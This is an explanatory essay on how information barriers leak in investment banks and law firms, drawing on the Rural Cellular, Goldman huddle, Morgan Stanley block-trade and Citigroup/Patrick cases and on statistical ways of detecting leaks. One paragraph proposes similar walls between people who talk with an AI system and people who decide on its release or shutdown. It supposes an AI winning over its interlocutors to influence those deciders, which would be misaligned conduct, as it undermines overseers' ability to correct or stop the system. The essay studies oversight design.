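# Leakage through information barriers in investment banks and law firms, and what it predicts for walls around those who decide about an AI system

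## What information barriers are and how a leak is found

An information barrier is the set of rules, access limits, physical separation and monitoring that a firm uses to try to stop information passing between its parts. Large banks depend on these barriers, called "Chinese walls" in older writing, because one part of a bank receives clients' secrets while another trades in markets where those secrets are worth money. Law firms use a narrower version, the ethical screen, to keep a single lawyer off a matter if that lawyer may hold an opponent's confidential information about it. A leak occurs when protected information or influence crosses a barrier without approval, whether or not anyone intended it.

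In early 2007 the US telephone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise it on a secret plan to buy Rural Cellular, a small mobile-phone company in Minnesota. The law professor Andrew Tuch recounts what followed in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (2014). JP Morgan owned no Rural Cellular shares when Verizon hired it, but its traders began buying them while its bankers were advising on the bid. By the end of June two of the bank's investment arms together held 2.4 percent of the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in the University of Texas at Austin's *Law professor in Wall Street Journal* (2008). On 30 July the companies announced the deal and Rural Cellular's shares jumped 34 percent.

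JP Morgan said its barriers had kept news of the deal from its traders. The Journal had no direct evidence of a leak and noted that one arm of a bank will sometimes buy such shares by chance. Regulators indicated that they were investigating but had taken no public action by the time Tuch wrote. The suspected leak therefore remains unproven, and the trades may have been luck.

The bankers who advised Verizon worked on the bank's private side, which receives clients' secrets through advisory work, underwriting and lending. The traders worked on the public side, which deals with the market through research, sales and trading. The bankers had inside information, which US law calls "material nonpublic information". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines inside information as information that is precise, is not public, concerns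 an issuer or its securities, and would probably move the price significantly if it came out. An intermediate step in a long process can meet this test, so talks about a takeover can be inside information well before anyone signs.

If the traders had known of the bid, Verizon would have been among those harmed, because purchases by an adviser's own traders can push up the price the client has to pay. Information can also do harm when it flows the other way, to the advisers. In 2011 Goldman Sachs advised El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while holding a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. Tuch points out that advisers who know of such a stake have a reason to steer their client toward terms that suit the buyer.

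### The parts of a barrier

Two documents describe how US firms build barriers. The NASD (1991), then the brokers' self-regulatory body, worked with the New York Stock Exchange to set out the "minimum elements" of an adequate barrier in a memo to brokerage firms. In September 2012, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reported on examinations of 19 brokerage firms, including six of the largest in the country. The 2012 report records examiners' observations without naming violators or counting leaks, so it is good evidence of where barriers were weak but not of how often information got through.

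The first barrier is physical separation. Private-side staff sit apart from sales and trading, usually behind doors that only certain key cards open, and keep separate files and support systems. Some firms also bar remote log-ins, block downloads to removable storage and let only approved members of a deal team open its documents. The law firm Proskauer, in its summary of the 2012 report, notes that examiners found some private-side areas with glass walls that passers-by could read through, and some support groups, such as IT and operations, with no physical barrier around them.

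Staff on the private side are supposed to share a secret only with colleagues who need to know it. Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards (2020), practitioners from two banks and a law firm, call this standard "somewhat amorphous" in *Protecting Firm and Client Information*. Their examples of people who might need to know include the trading desk that serves the client, supervisors, operations, legal, human resources, risk, finance, IT, tax and the employees who produce business metrics. On a large deal that can be a lot of people, any of whom could leak the secret.

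The compliance department, through a unit often called the control room, keeps lists of companies the firm holds secrets about. A restricted list circulates within the firm and limits or forbids trading in the securities on it. Only a few people see a watch list, which generally leaves trading free, but compliance or legal staff closely examine any trades in the securities on it. The watch list is secret, and trading stays open, because a sudden ban on one company's shares would alert traders that something was happening there. Both lists depend on judgment about when to add and remove names. The 2012 examiners criticised firms that waited for a formal mandate from the client before listing a company, and firms that removed the name once a deal became public although their bankers were still working on it.

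When a banker needs a trader's or an analyst's help, the firm carries out a wall-crossing, in which it gives a named public-side employee the secret, with approval and a record. The 1991 memo requires the record to contain the employee's name and department, the date, the company concerned and the person who asked for the crossing. The firm then treats the employee as a temporary member of the investment banking department. The NASD recognised that a question can give the secret away. If a banker asks an analyst for everything on one small phone company, the scope of the request may tip the analyst off, so the banker may have to bring the analyst over the wall before asking. Some of the firms examined in 2012 gave traders secrets in properly documented crossings but then made no focused review of their trading.

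The widest gaps are in the monitoring of communications. Firms required private-side staff to mark emails as fit to leave the department, or switched off address autocomplete. But some reviewers checked only who had sent and received a message, some firms did not review the email of compliance and IT staff, and some did not monitor internal chat rooms. Spoken contact went almost entirely unmonitored. The SEC (2012), announcing the report, listed first among its concerns the "significant amount of informal, undocumented interaction" between groups that held secrets and groups that could profit from them. Firms considered such conversations too numerous to document and relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves.

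Some people, such as compliance staff and senior managers, have to see both sides of a barrier and are said to be above the wall. A barrier between two departments does little if both report to the same person, who sees information from both. The examiners found executives who received inside information from one business while running another that could have profited from it, with few if any restrictions or checks.

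### What the law requires

Section 15(g), which Congress added to the US Securities Exchange Act in 1988, requires brokerage firms to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. Because the duty concerns the policies themselves, the SEC can act against a firm for a weak barrier without proving that anyone traded on inside information.

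A firm can adopt policies and still violate Section 15(g) by failing to enforce them. Day, writing for compliance professionals, describes the brokerage firm Sidoti, whose chief executive had roles in research, in investment banking and in advising a fund. After SEC examiners raised concerns, Sidoti adopted policies that required separate premises, email monitoring and limits on the fund's trading. Its procedures were not reasonably designed to enforce those policies, and the firm was found to have willfully violated the section. A policy can also fail because of its wording. In 2016 the SEC censured Deutsche Bank's US securities arm, whose ban on sharing "research in process" applied only once an analyst had definitely decided to publish and had developed a thesis. According to Barrack and colleagues, analysts used that definition to pass new ideas to favoured customers while still drafting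 the report. The firm paid a $9 million penalty.

European law approaches the matter from the other end. Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation defines insider dealing, which is in essence trading on inside information, and Article 14 prohibits it. A bank could hardly function if everything its bankers knew counted against its traders. Article 9(1) deals with this. A bank that holds inside information does not count as having used it merely because it traded, provided that two conditions hold:

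- The bank has adequate and effective internal arrangements which ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade, nor anyone who may have influenced that decision, had the information.
- The bank has not encouraged, recommended, induced or otherwise influenced the person who traded.

The second condition covers influence even when no information is passed on. A bank loses its protection if a manager who knows of a takeover tells a trader to buy the target, even without giving a reason. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, treats Article 9 as a presumption that a bank meeting the conditions did not use the information. Under Article 9(6), an authority can still find an offence if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade.

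So the US provision requires a barrier, which is judged by its design and enforcement, while the European one protects banks whose barrier works. The European test is stricter on paper, since the arrangements must "effectively ensure" the result, but an authority that doubts the result has difficulty showing that information moved.

### Legal effect and practical effect

A barrier can protect a bank from blame, which is its legal effect, and keep information where it belongs, which is its practical effect. Norman Poser of Brooklyn Law School separated the two in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (1988). He accepted that barriers sometimes stop confidential information, but thought the evidence too thin to support a legal defence and suspected that at some firms the barrier was "nothing but a convenient fiction". Tuch later made the gap between the two effects the centre of his argument.

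An agent must tell a client what it knows that bears on the client's affairs, and must keep other clients' secrets. The law ordinarily attributes what one employee knows to the whole firm. A bank that secretly advises Verizon and also advises ordinary investors who own shares in phone companies would then have to break one duty to keep the other. The law can remove this conflict by treating each side of an information barrier as a separate firm.

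A federal court in New York reasoned in this way in a case that the AFTRA Retirement Fund's trustees brought against JP Morgan. The bank had invested asset-management clients' money in securities of a company called Sigma Finance while also dealing with Sigma on its own account. When Sigma became insolvent, the clients lost their investments and the bank made $1.9 billion. The court held that the bank had not breached its duty to avoid conflicts of interest, because the people on each side of the barrier had decided independently. Nobody had alleged that the barrier leaked, so the court did not test it. The parties settled before a trial could decide the one remaining question, whether the asset managers themselves knew of the bank's internal prediction that Sigma would fail.

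Tuch cites studies that found banks traded profitably in takeover targets while advising the bidders, and others that found the same of banks that lent to the companies concerned. These statistical inferences cover many deals and cannot show what happened in any one of them. Tuch explains the pattern by incentives and the difficulty of proof. Much of the harm from a leak falls on other investors, who have no contract with the bank and cannot discipline it, and many companies hire a takeover adviser only once and do not know what to watch for. Proprietary trading, in which a bank trades with its own money for its own profit, strengthened the temptation. The Volcker Rule, part of the US reforms after the 2008 crisis, has since banned most short-term proprietary trading at banks, but it still allows trading for clients and longer-term investment.

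The studies cover settings where public records show that a bank held a secret, and in those settings the secret was usually worth a lot of money to a trader. Barriers may work better where the reward for breaching them is smaller, so the studies don't show that barriers in general are useless.

### How leaks come to light

Some leaks surface because a participant confesses or investigators find a message. This is the best evidence, since it can identify the tipper (who passed the information on), the tippee (who received it) and what was passed. It is also rare, because the only witnesses are often the people who did wrong. An SEC enforcement director whom Tuch quotes conceded that investigators seldom find a "smoking gun". Wiretaps have helped in insider-trading prosecutions, but they usually need a judge's approval in advance, so they are poorly suited to leaks that are suspected only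 afterwards. Confessions and messages also miss what people said aloud and did not write down, and what employees gave away without noticing and so cannot confess.

Access logs are a second source. Firms can record which key card opened a door and which employee opened a file, and the 2012 report commended firms that did. A log can show that someone reached the information, but not that they passed it on. The virtual data rooms in which parties to a deal share documents also kept an audit trail, but firms did not always preserve it after the deal closed, which is roughly when an investigator would first want it.

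An access log is least useful for finding a leak when the access was permitted. At the New York office of Mizuho Securities, two trading desks shared a floor. One handled companies' purchases of their own shares. Before the market opened, it routinely sent the other desk the size and price limit of the day's orders, and it also entered them in a system that the other desk could open. Sales traders on that second desk passed the information to other customers. The SEC's 2018 order, which Barrack and colleagues summarise, imposed a $1.25 million penalty. A log of the system would have shown staff using it as the firm had set it up. Both desks were on the public side, so the information leaked without crossing the main barrier.

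That leaves trading patterns, so compliance staff and regulators look for trades that were too well timed and work backwards to the information. A well-timed trade can also have innocent explanations, and a reviewer can accept one too readily. In 2014 the SEC fined Wells Fargo Advisors $5 million after one of its brokers traded on news, learned from a customer, that a private equity firm meant to buy Burger King. The information came from outside the firm, so no internal barrier would have stopped it. The firm's reviewers did pick out the broker's trades. They noted that the broker had bought within ten days of the announcement, worked in the same city as Burger King, and shared Brazilian nationality with many of the customers and with the fund making the purchase. They closed the review without investigating further.

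Regulators with more resources have also failed to prove leaks they suspected. The SEC once investigated several firms for years on suspicion of leaking information about customers' orders. It had a great deal of data but closed the investigations without charges. Trading records also miss anyone who learned a secret and either did not act on it or decided not to buy.

### Separating a leak from luck and skill

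If there are enough trades to compare, statistics can rule out some of the innocent explanations. *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls* (Tuch, 2014) proposes that regulators calculate a bank's return on shares about which it held secrets, adjusted for market movements, and compare it with three benchmarks. The first is the bank's return on everything else it traded, which should also be high if its traders are skilled. The second is comparable banks' return on the same shares, which should be high if the shares were easy to profit from. The third is the bank's own return on those shares when it held no secrets about them. If the bank's return is high but none of the benchmarks is, skill and coincidence become unlikely explanations.

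A difference-in-differences comparison combines the second and third benchmarks with the comparable banks' return in ordinary times. It takes the change in the bank's return when it came to hold the secret and subtracts the change over the same period among banks that did not hold it. The figures here are invented and give average returns above the market on the same group of shares.

| | Ordinary months | Months when the adviser holds the secret | Change |
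|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser bank | 1% | 6% | +5 points |
| Comparable banks | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The result is (6 − 1) − (3 − 2) = 4 percentage points. Comparing the adviser's 6 percent only with its own ordinary 1 percent would give 5 points, which is too high because it includes a 1-point rise that the other banks also had. Comparing it only with the other banks' 3 percent would give 3 points, which is too low because the adviser normally does 1 point worse than they do in these shares.

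The 4 points are evidence of a leak only if, without the secret, the adviser's return would have risen by the same 1 point as everyone else's. This would be false if, say, the bank had hired a gifted telecoms trader in the month it won the telecoms mandate. The comparison also needs many deals, since the average of a few could easily be chance, so it cannot prove a leak in a single takeover such as Rural Cellular. A result of zero would not prove that the barrier held, because if the secret had also reached the comparable banks, their returns would rise too and the difference would shrink. Tuch expects banks to hire their own experts to dispute the figures, and some to arrange their trading to spoil the test.

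A barrier of this kind could also separate the people whose job is to talk with, test or use an AI system (its interlocutors) from the people who decide whether to release, restrict or shut it down (its deciders). The aim would be to prevent a system that won over its interlocutors from influencing its deciders through them. Banks and law firms have maintained such barriers for decades under scrutiny from regulators and courts. The cases below come from them because their leaks are on record, often with the route the information took.

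## Talk between desks: Goldman Sachs's research huddles and Morgan Stanley's block trades

Goldman Sachs in 2012 and Morgan Stanley in 2024 each settled US charges over conversations that employees had as part of their ordinary work. Regulators found a serious risk that Goldman's research analysts would reveal their upcoming recommendations, but the charges did not depend on proof that any analyst had done so. Morgan Stanley admitted that two of its employees had disclosed clients' plans over several years.

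The Goldman case grew out of an earlier scandal. Banks' research analysts publish earnings forecasts and ratings such as "buy" or "sell" on companies. During the dot-com boom, several banks published biased research to win investment banking work from the companies they covered. Ten banks settled charges in April 2003 for $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits (Posner, 2003), and two more settled in 2004. The settlement barred analysts and investment bankers from speaking directly to each other except in listed circumstances, often with a lawyer or compliance officer present. A banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which succeeded the NASD, adopted Rule 2241 for the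 whole industry. The rule requires information barriers and bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, but it lets firms allow harmless contact. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The federal court in New York approved this for Morgan Stanley on 16 December, according to NYU Law's *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2025). The separation now rests mainly on Rule 2241, and FINRA is reviewing its research rules to streamline them. It held a roundtable in January 2026 and was still gathering views late in the year.

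### Goldman Sachs's huddles

The settlement kept analysts away from investment bankers, but not from traders. Banks also had to find new ways to pay for research. Massachusetts regulators alleged that this was why Goldman began offering favoured clients its analysts' unpublished short-term ideas, according to Galloway and Fries, lawyers at Goodwin Procter who summarised the state's 2011 settlement with the bank.

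In 2006 Goldman started weekly meetings, called huddles, where analysts shared their best short-term trading ideas and traders, who dealt with clients, gave their views of the market. Salespeople sometimes attended. According to FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures*, the firm did not stop clients from taking part directly. In 2007 Goldman added the Asymmetric Service Initiative, in which analysts telephoned selected clients with ideas from the huddles. About 180 hedge funds and investment managers received these calls, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims*.

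Goldman chose the clients by the trading revenue they brought in or might bring in, and moved them up or down its list as that revenue changed. IR Magazine's *Goldman fined after huddle probe*, drawing on the Massachusetts settlement, reports that internal documents put the programme's extra commissions at $199 million in 2007. Managers also considered analysts' contributions to the huddles in performance reviews, which could affect the analysts' pay.

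The huddles could reveal research before it was published. A downgrade by a large bank can push a share price down, so a trader who hears of it a day early can sell before everyone else. Adding a stock to Goldman's "conviction list" of its strongest recommendations could also move its price. Analysts sometimes discussed a company in a huddle while they were considering changing its rating or its place on that list. Analysts and traders both worked on the public side, so a preview would not have crossed the bank's main barrier, just as the order details at Mizuho did not cross that bank's. But Goldman already had a policy against giving unpublished research to selected people, and the Massachusetts regulators found that the client service broke it.

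In a 2008 example from FINRA, an analyst told a huddle that companies with consumer and small-business exposure, one of which the analyst named, would be "under pressure in the current environment". The next day the analyst asked for and received approval to cut that company's rating from "neutral" to "sell" and put it on the conviction sell list, and Goldman published the change the same day. The quoted remark did not mention a rating, and it was already well known in 2008 that such companies were struggling. A trader who knew the analyst's habits might still have guessed that a downgrade was coming. FINRA faulted Goldman for not reviewing the huddles well enough to find out whether remarks like this were previews of rating changes.

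FINRA also found that Goldman had no adequate system for spotting trades made ahead of research changes by employees, large clients or the firm itself. Goldman failed to detect or properly investigate a rise in its proprietary trading before it added shares to the conviction list, and spikes in trading volume immediately before other additions. It also let pass some trades that were unusually large or profitable, or unusual for the account. Such trades can have innocent explanations, which a prompt review might have tested.

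Goldman agreed in April 2012 to pay $22 million, half to the SEC and half to FINRA, in addition to a $10 million fine to Massachusetts the year before. The SEC (2012) charged it under Section 15(g) with failing to control a "serious risk" that analysts could share inside information, but did not charge any actual misuse. Goldman admitted only facts that it had already admitted in Massachusetts, and neither admitted nor denied the rest. The Massachusetts order was also expressly not a finding of fraud. Selected clients did receive unpublished trading ideas, but the regulators did not establish whether any of them received advance word of a rating change.

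Goldman had settled a similar charge in 2003, when it paid more than $9.3 million. The SEC had found that Goldman's policies covered confidential information in general but did not address inside information from outside consultants, in that case about 30-year US Treasury bonds. The huddles were also a new channel, and the business side opened it before compliance staff had adapted the rules.

The public learned of the huddles from the Wall Street Journal in 2009, not from Goldman's own monitoring. A two-year Massachusetts investigation ended with the firm agreeing to stop both the meetings and the client service, according to Bloomberg News' *Goldman to Pay $10 Mil Fine and Stop Huddles*.

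### Morgan Stanley's block trades

A block trade is the private sale of a very large number of shares at once. The seller is often a private equity firm that wants a guaranteed price instead of the risk of selling gradually on the open market. A bank buys the whole block with its own money, at a discount to the market price, and quickly resells it to hedge funds and other investors for slightly more. In May 2021 Morgan Stanley bought 10.63 million shares of the shipping company Star Bulk at $21.05 and offered them to investors at $21.40, a difference of about $3.7 million in total. The discount is meant to compensate the bank for the risk of losing money if the price drops sharply before it finds buyers.

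News of a coming block is valuable because prices tend to fall when so many shares come up for sale. An investor who hears of one can sell the stock short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return them, making a profit if the price has fallen. The short selling can itself push the price down. Banks usually bid at a discount to that day's closing price, so if the price falls before the close, the block's seller receives less money.

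Morgan Stanley used the fear of leaks to win business. The *Non-Prosecution Agreement with Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024) quotes marketing slides that warned sellers about leaks from auctions among several banks and offered a "confidential dialogue" with Morgan Stanley alone. One employee told a seller that rival banks wall-crossed traders to help set the price, "which leads to leaks", while Morgan Stanley did everything on the private side. The syndicate desk, which bought and resold the blocks, was on the private side, but the leaks came from its head, whom the SEC (2024) names as Pawan Passi, and a senior colleague.

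From 2018 to August 2021 Passi and the colleague told favoured hedge funds about blocks while the bank was still bidding for them or negotiating with the sellers. They passed on the size, timing and likely price of the sale, who was selling and why, and how sensitive the seller was to price. The funds sold the shares short, and Passi promised them enough shares from the block to cover what they had borrowed. He and one trader called this "protecting" the trader. The arrangement helped the bank because the funds had to buy back the shares they had shorted, so Passi could bid for a block knowing that he had buyers for part of it. The bank still charged sellers for taking on the risk of a falling price, while its employees shifted some of that risk back to the sellers.

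On 17 May 2021 Passi told the founder of a New York hedge fund that a block of about ten million Star Bulk shares was coming up for sale, although a colleague had warned him that the seller was "VERY focused on confidentiality". The fund, which had never traded in Star Bulk, sold short about 1.2 million shares over four days. On 20 May the price fell 6.8 percent and the sale did not go ahead. The seller later asked Passi whether Morgan Stanley had leaked the plan, and he assured it that nobody there had told investors. The price recovered, the sale went through on 24 May, and the fund received two million of the shares. In June the same seller planned another block sale and raised the May price fall with the bank. Half an hour before a call with the seller, Passi told the same fund about the plan and suggested that it sell some of its Star Bulk shares and replace them with "cheaper stock"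 from the block.

The price fall alone would not prove a leak, because 20 May was the first trading day after Star Bulk published its quarterly earnings. The short selling may explain only part of the fall, although the seller noticed that similar companies' shares had not fallen. The calls are much better evidence. Morgan Stanley had not recorded them, but prosecutors obtained them, and the firm admitted the facts that prosecutors set out about 16 blocks.

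A few words could be enough to leak a trade. In June 2018 a seller invited Morgan Stanley to bid for ten million shares of Canada Goose, a maker of winter coats, on condition that it tell nobody outside the firm. Thirty-five minutes later a hedge fund trader called Passi's colleague and asked what to focus on that night. The colleague replied, "How is your store of cold weather jackets," which a transcript search for the company's name would have missed. Within minutes the trader began building a short position of almost 200,000 shares, which earned about $760,000. Another bank won the block.

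Some people became suspicious but couldn't prove anything. The seller of a block of shares in the radio company iHeartMedia stopped work on the sale in August 2021, when the price fell despite good earnings, and told Passi that the fall "smells fishy". Passi replied that the seller could be right and mentioned another bank. A Morgan Stanley employee on the public side asked him in astonishment how investors were "set up" before every block, and Passi again blamed competitors. By then he had told one hedge fund about the iHeartMedia block and asked his colleague to sound out a trader at another, with whom the colleague was sharing a rented holiday house.

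Besides these leaks to people outside the firm, the SEC found that the syndicate desk gave information to Morgan Stanley's own public-side traders in the Institutional Equity Division. Despite what the marketing claimed, the desk consulted those traders about the market for a share to price a block. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024), the desk wall-crossed the traders first if it planned to sell the shares in an SEC-registered offering, which barred them from trading those shares. It typically skipped this step for unregistered blocks. The traders it consulted then remained free to trade, and the firm did not have to put the company on its watch list, though it often did.

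The division sold shares short while the desk was discussing blocks of the same shares with sellers. In some cases the division received shares from the block to cover those positions, as the hedge funds did. The SEC found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce its barrier and so could not properly check whether the division's traders had acted on what the desk told them, but it did not find that they had. This part of the case is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than the recorded calls, and it comes from a settlement order that no court tested.

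Morgan Stanley's monitoring flagged some of the trades. On 16 and 17 February 2021, one of the division's desks triggered a compliance alert by building up a short position while the syndicate desk was negotiating a block. The firm reviewed the alert almost a year later. It concluded that nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours, because the firm had bought the block overnight. But the syndicate desk had been negotiating during those two days, so it had confidential information it could have passed on well before the purchase.

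Prosecutors also found that bankers often promised sellers complete secrecy, but the firm had no system for recording the promise or telling the syndicate desk about it. For certain unregistered blocks, SEC rules forbid a bank to line up buyers in advance, and employees signed letters certifying that nobody had done so. They assumed that Passi and his colleague had followed the rule, but the firm had no process to check, and Passi's own supervisor either did not know the rule or misunderstood it. Prosecutors nevertheless reduced the fine range, partly because the firm had "an effective compliance and ethics program" when the offence occurred.

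Morgan Stanley paid about $249 million in total. The agencies' figures add up to more because each gave credit for payments to the other. The SEC ordered the firm to give up $138.3 million in profits from 28 transactions, plus $28.1 million in interest, and to pay an $83 million penalty. Prosecutors required it to forfeit $72.5 million, repay sellers $64.0 million and pay a $16.9 million fine. The SEC counted the forfeiture and repayments towards its own total, which left it about $113 million to collect, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley to pay $249 million to end block trade probes*. Passi paid a $250,000 penalty and accepted restrictions on working in the industry. Prosecutors charged him with securities fraud but agreed to defer the case under a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024).

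### Analysts whose bank also lends

Investigators can rarely listen to the conversations in which secrets pass, so Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, looked for the effects of such conversations. They asked whether a bank's analysts forecast a company's earnings more accurately once the bank has lent it money. Borrowers often give lenders financial statements, revenue projections and acquisition plans that the public has not seen. If the barrier between lenders and analysts holds, this information should not improve the analysts' forecasts.

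Martin and Chen combined records of syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company, with analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share. They measured how much more accurate a lending bank's analyst became about the borrower after the loan. They compared this with the same analyst's record on companies that had not borrowed from the bank, and with the record of analysts from outside banks on the same borrower. This follows the same logic as the difference-in-differences comparison described earlier, but uses forecast errors instead of trading returns.

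Relative to these benchmarks, the lending bank's analysts cut their error by about 17 percent of the average error in the sample. The improvement was larger for small companies and those on which analysts disagreed, where public information is presumably thinnest. It was concentrated among borrowers with bad news to come or high credit risk, and among loans with financial covenants, such as a limit on the borrower's total debt.

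Martin and Chen found that the accuracy of a lending bank's analysts increased after the loan. If those analysts had simply followed the company for longer, or if the bank lent mostly in industries where its analysts were strong, they would have had the same advantage before the loan. Analysts who were improving in general would have improved on other companies as well. If the borrower had become easier to predict, outside analysts would have become more accurate too.

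The gain also appeared only when the analyst's bank was a lead arranger of the loan. A lead arranger negotiates with the borrower, examines its finances and usually monitors it for the other banks, which mainly contribute money. Its loan officers therefore have the most information to let slip. Analysts at the other lenders did not gain, though they should have if analysts did better merely because their bank had money at stake.

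This evidence does not quite rule out explanations other than a leak. A lead arranger is likely to have closer ties with the company, so its analyst may get more time with the company's managers. The analyst may also work harder on a company that has become an important client, and extra work should help most with small, obscure companies, where the gain was larger. The bad-news result counts against the explanation that analysts get more time with managers, since managers have little reason to volunteer bad news to an analyst but often have to report it to a lender. It counts less against harder work, because a diligent analyst might also find bad news. A bank might also choose to lead a loan when its analysts have already come to understand the company unusually well.

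A leak explains the whole pattern more simply than any of these, and Martin and Chen favour that explanation. Their data cannot identify any particular conversation or who started it. Martin says the information "somehow leaked out or was shared with the equity analysts".

### Conversations that were part of the job

Goldman's analysts and Morgan Stanley's syndicate desk already had all the access they needed. The analysts were supposed to talk to traders, and the syndicate desk was supposed to talk to investors so that it could gauge the market, price blocks of shares and sell them. Key cards, file permissions and separate floors control who can reach a secret, but not what someone who properly holds it says on a permitted call.

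Both banks also made money from the talk. Goldman rewarded it officially, since the huddles brought in commissions and counted in analysts' reviews. But Morgan Stanley prohibited what Passi and his colleague did, trained them on the policy every year and made them certify that they complied. Prosecutors accepted that the colleagues who marketed the service did not know about the leaks. Still, the 16 blocks earned the desk more than $72 million, and the leaks let it bid more competitively, so to the firm the desk would have looked good at its job. The sellers bore the cost, and they could see the price falling without knowing why.

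The 2003 settlement required a chaperone to listen when analysts and investment bankers talked. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 to dropping this requirement. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 already requires barriers and lets firms use chaperones where they fit. He noted that the settlement had not stopped analysts at several of the banks it covered from improperly soliciting business in connection with a planned share offering in 2014. This is not strong evidence about chaperones, because they monitored analysts' conversations with bankers at their own firm, not their pitches to companies. Cook also noted that regulators had never brought a research case under the settlement, which could mean that the chaperones were unnecessary or that they worked.

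Morgan Stanley chose a different remedy after it learned of the criminal investigation. Its new policy bars employees from discussing a specific company or its shares once talks with a seller have begun, unless management and the legal and compliance division approve in advance. Employees and reviewers no longer have to judge whether a particular remark would give the secret away. The rule is still hard to enforce on unrecorded calls, and a joke about winter jackets would be easy to miss even on a recorded one. Sudden silence about one company could also alert investors, just as a sudden trading ban would.

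## A warning that carried information: the Citigroup case in Australia

On Friday 19 August 2005, a manager at Citigroup in Australia took one of the bank's traders outside and told him, without giving a reason, to stop buying shares in Patrick Corporation, a port operator. Elsewhere in the bank, advisers were helping the transport group Toll Holdings prepare a takeover bid for Patrick, which Toll planned to announce on Monday. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's markets regulator, sued Citigroup in 2006. It argued, among other things, that the trader had worked out from the instruction that his bank was advising Toll.

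Justice Jacobson of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the whole case in June 2007. His judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007), draws on internal emails and sworn testimony, some of it tested in cross-examination, so it is a fuller record than a settlement order. It follows the afternoon almost minute by minute.

### The afternoon of 19 August

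Two private-side teams at Citigroup worked for Toll. Grant Dempsey's bankers advised on its bid for Patrick. Mark Bartels's team had quietly bought about 4.3 percent of Patrick for Toll since January and reported to it on trading in the shares. By Thursday 18 August newspapers were reporting rumours of a bid.

Andrew Manchee, one of the bank's five proprietary traders, worked on the public side. Nobody had told him about the bid, and ASIC accepted that he had no inside information when he bought. By 3 pm on Friday he had bought exactly one million Patrick shares at 5.90 to 6.05 Australian dollars each. He sold 25,000 to see whether there was still demand, then bought another 167,352 by 3:19 pm. He then held about 1.14 million shares, worth roughly $7 million. His limit was $10 million.

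Bartels noticed the buying and called Malcolm Sinclair, the head of equities. Sinclair ran the public-side trading business but sat on the private side, and he knew about the bid. Shortly after 3 pm he asked Paul Darwell, Manchee's manager on the public side, whether Citigroup was buying Patrick shares and who was responsible. Darwell made enquiries and named Manchee. Sinclair told him in one of their conversations, "we may have a problem". Darwell later said he had thought the rumours might be true and Citigroup might be involved. He didn't ask, because the answer might have stopped him doing his job.

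Darwell then rang Manchee and said, "Can we go down for a cigarette?" On the pavement he asked how many shares Manchee had bought and why he was being so aggressive. Manchee mentioned hedge fund trading, price charts, volume and the rumours. Darwell said, "Don't buy any more". Manchee went back to his desk and began to sell at 3:37 pm. In about half an hour he sold 192,352 shares at $6.20 to $6.45.

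Bartels had also alerted Peter Monaci, a senior compliance officer. Before 4 pm Sinclair told Monaci that he had asked Darwell to look into the trading, and suggested calling him in. "Wait, hang on, Paul is public side," Monaci replied. He proposed telling Darwell that the bank's surveillance had picked up the trades and that they expected a query from the stock exchange. Monaci did expect a query, so the explanation was believable, and it would draw attention away from Toll. But Sinclair had already spoken to Darwell, without first getting the clearance from legal or compliance staff that the bank's procedures required.

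That evening Sinclair, Monaci, the chief executive and the general counsel phoned Bartels to ask whether they should tell Toll about the shares. Bartels thought it unnecessary. Nobody told Dempsey either, so the bankers advising Toll did not know that their own bank would gain if Patrick's share price rose.

Toll announced its offer on Monday morning, valuing Patrick at $6.70 a share, and Patrick's shares opened at $7.15. At that price, the shares Manchee had sold on Friday would have been worth roughly $135,000 to $183,000 more.

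### What the trader could have worked out

Manchee had already heard the rumour that Toll would bid, but he did not know that Citigroup was advising Toll. An unexplained order to stop could have suggested that it was. A trader who receives such an order will look for the reason. Usually the reason is that he is taking too much risk, but this was not the obvious explanation for Manchee, who was well within his limit.

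How much an unexplained order reveals depends on how often managers give one for other reasons. To take invented figures, suppose a trader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his bank is advising the bidder. If it is, his manager will stop him half the time. If it isn't, his manager will stop him 5 percent of the time, for ordinary reasons of risk. Once the order comes, the chance that the bank is advising the bidder is

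(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71 percent.

If managers stopped ordinary trades a quarter of the time, the same order would raise the chance to only 33 percent. Monaci's story about the stock exchange would have worked the same way, by giving Darwell another likely reason for the questions.

Australian law can treat such a deduction as inside information, because the statute's definition of information includes "matters of supposition". Jacobson rejected Citigroup's argument that a trader's private thoughts could not count. Someone must communicate the hint, by words or conduct, but whatever the listener infers from it is also information. A manager can therefore pass on inside information without mentioning the secret.

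ASIC relied on what Manchee had said when it examined him in December 2005. He said he "probably assumed" that the order had something to do with the takeover rumours, and that perhaps he had thought Darwell knew of some involvement by Citigroup and could not tell him. Later in the examination he denied that this had been obvious to him. In court he tried to take back part of his evidence, saying he had treated the questions as hypothetical.

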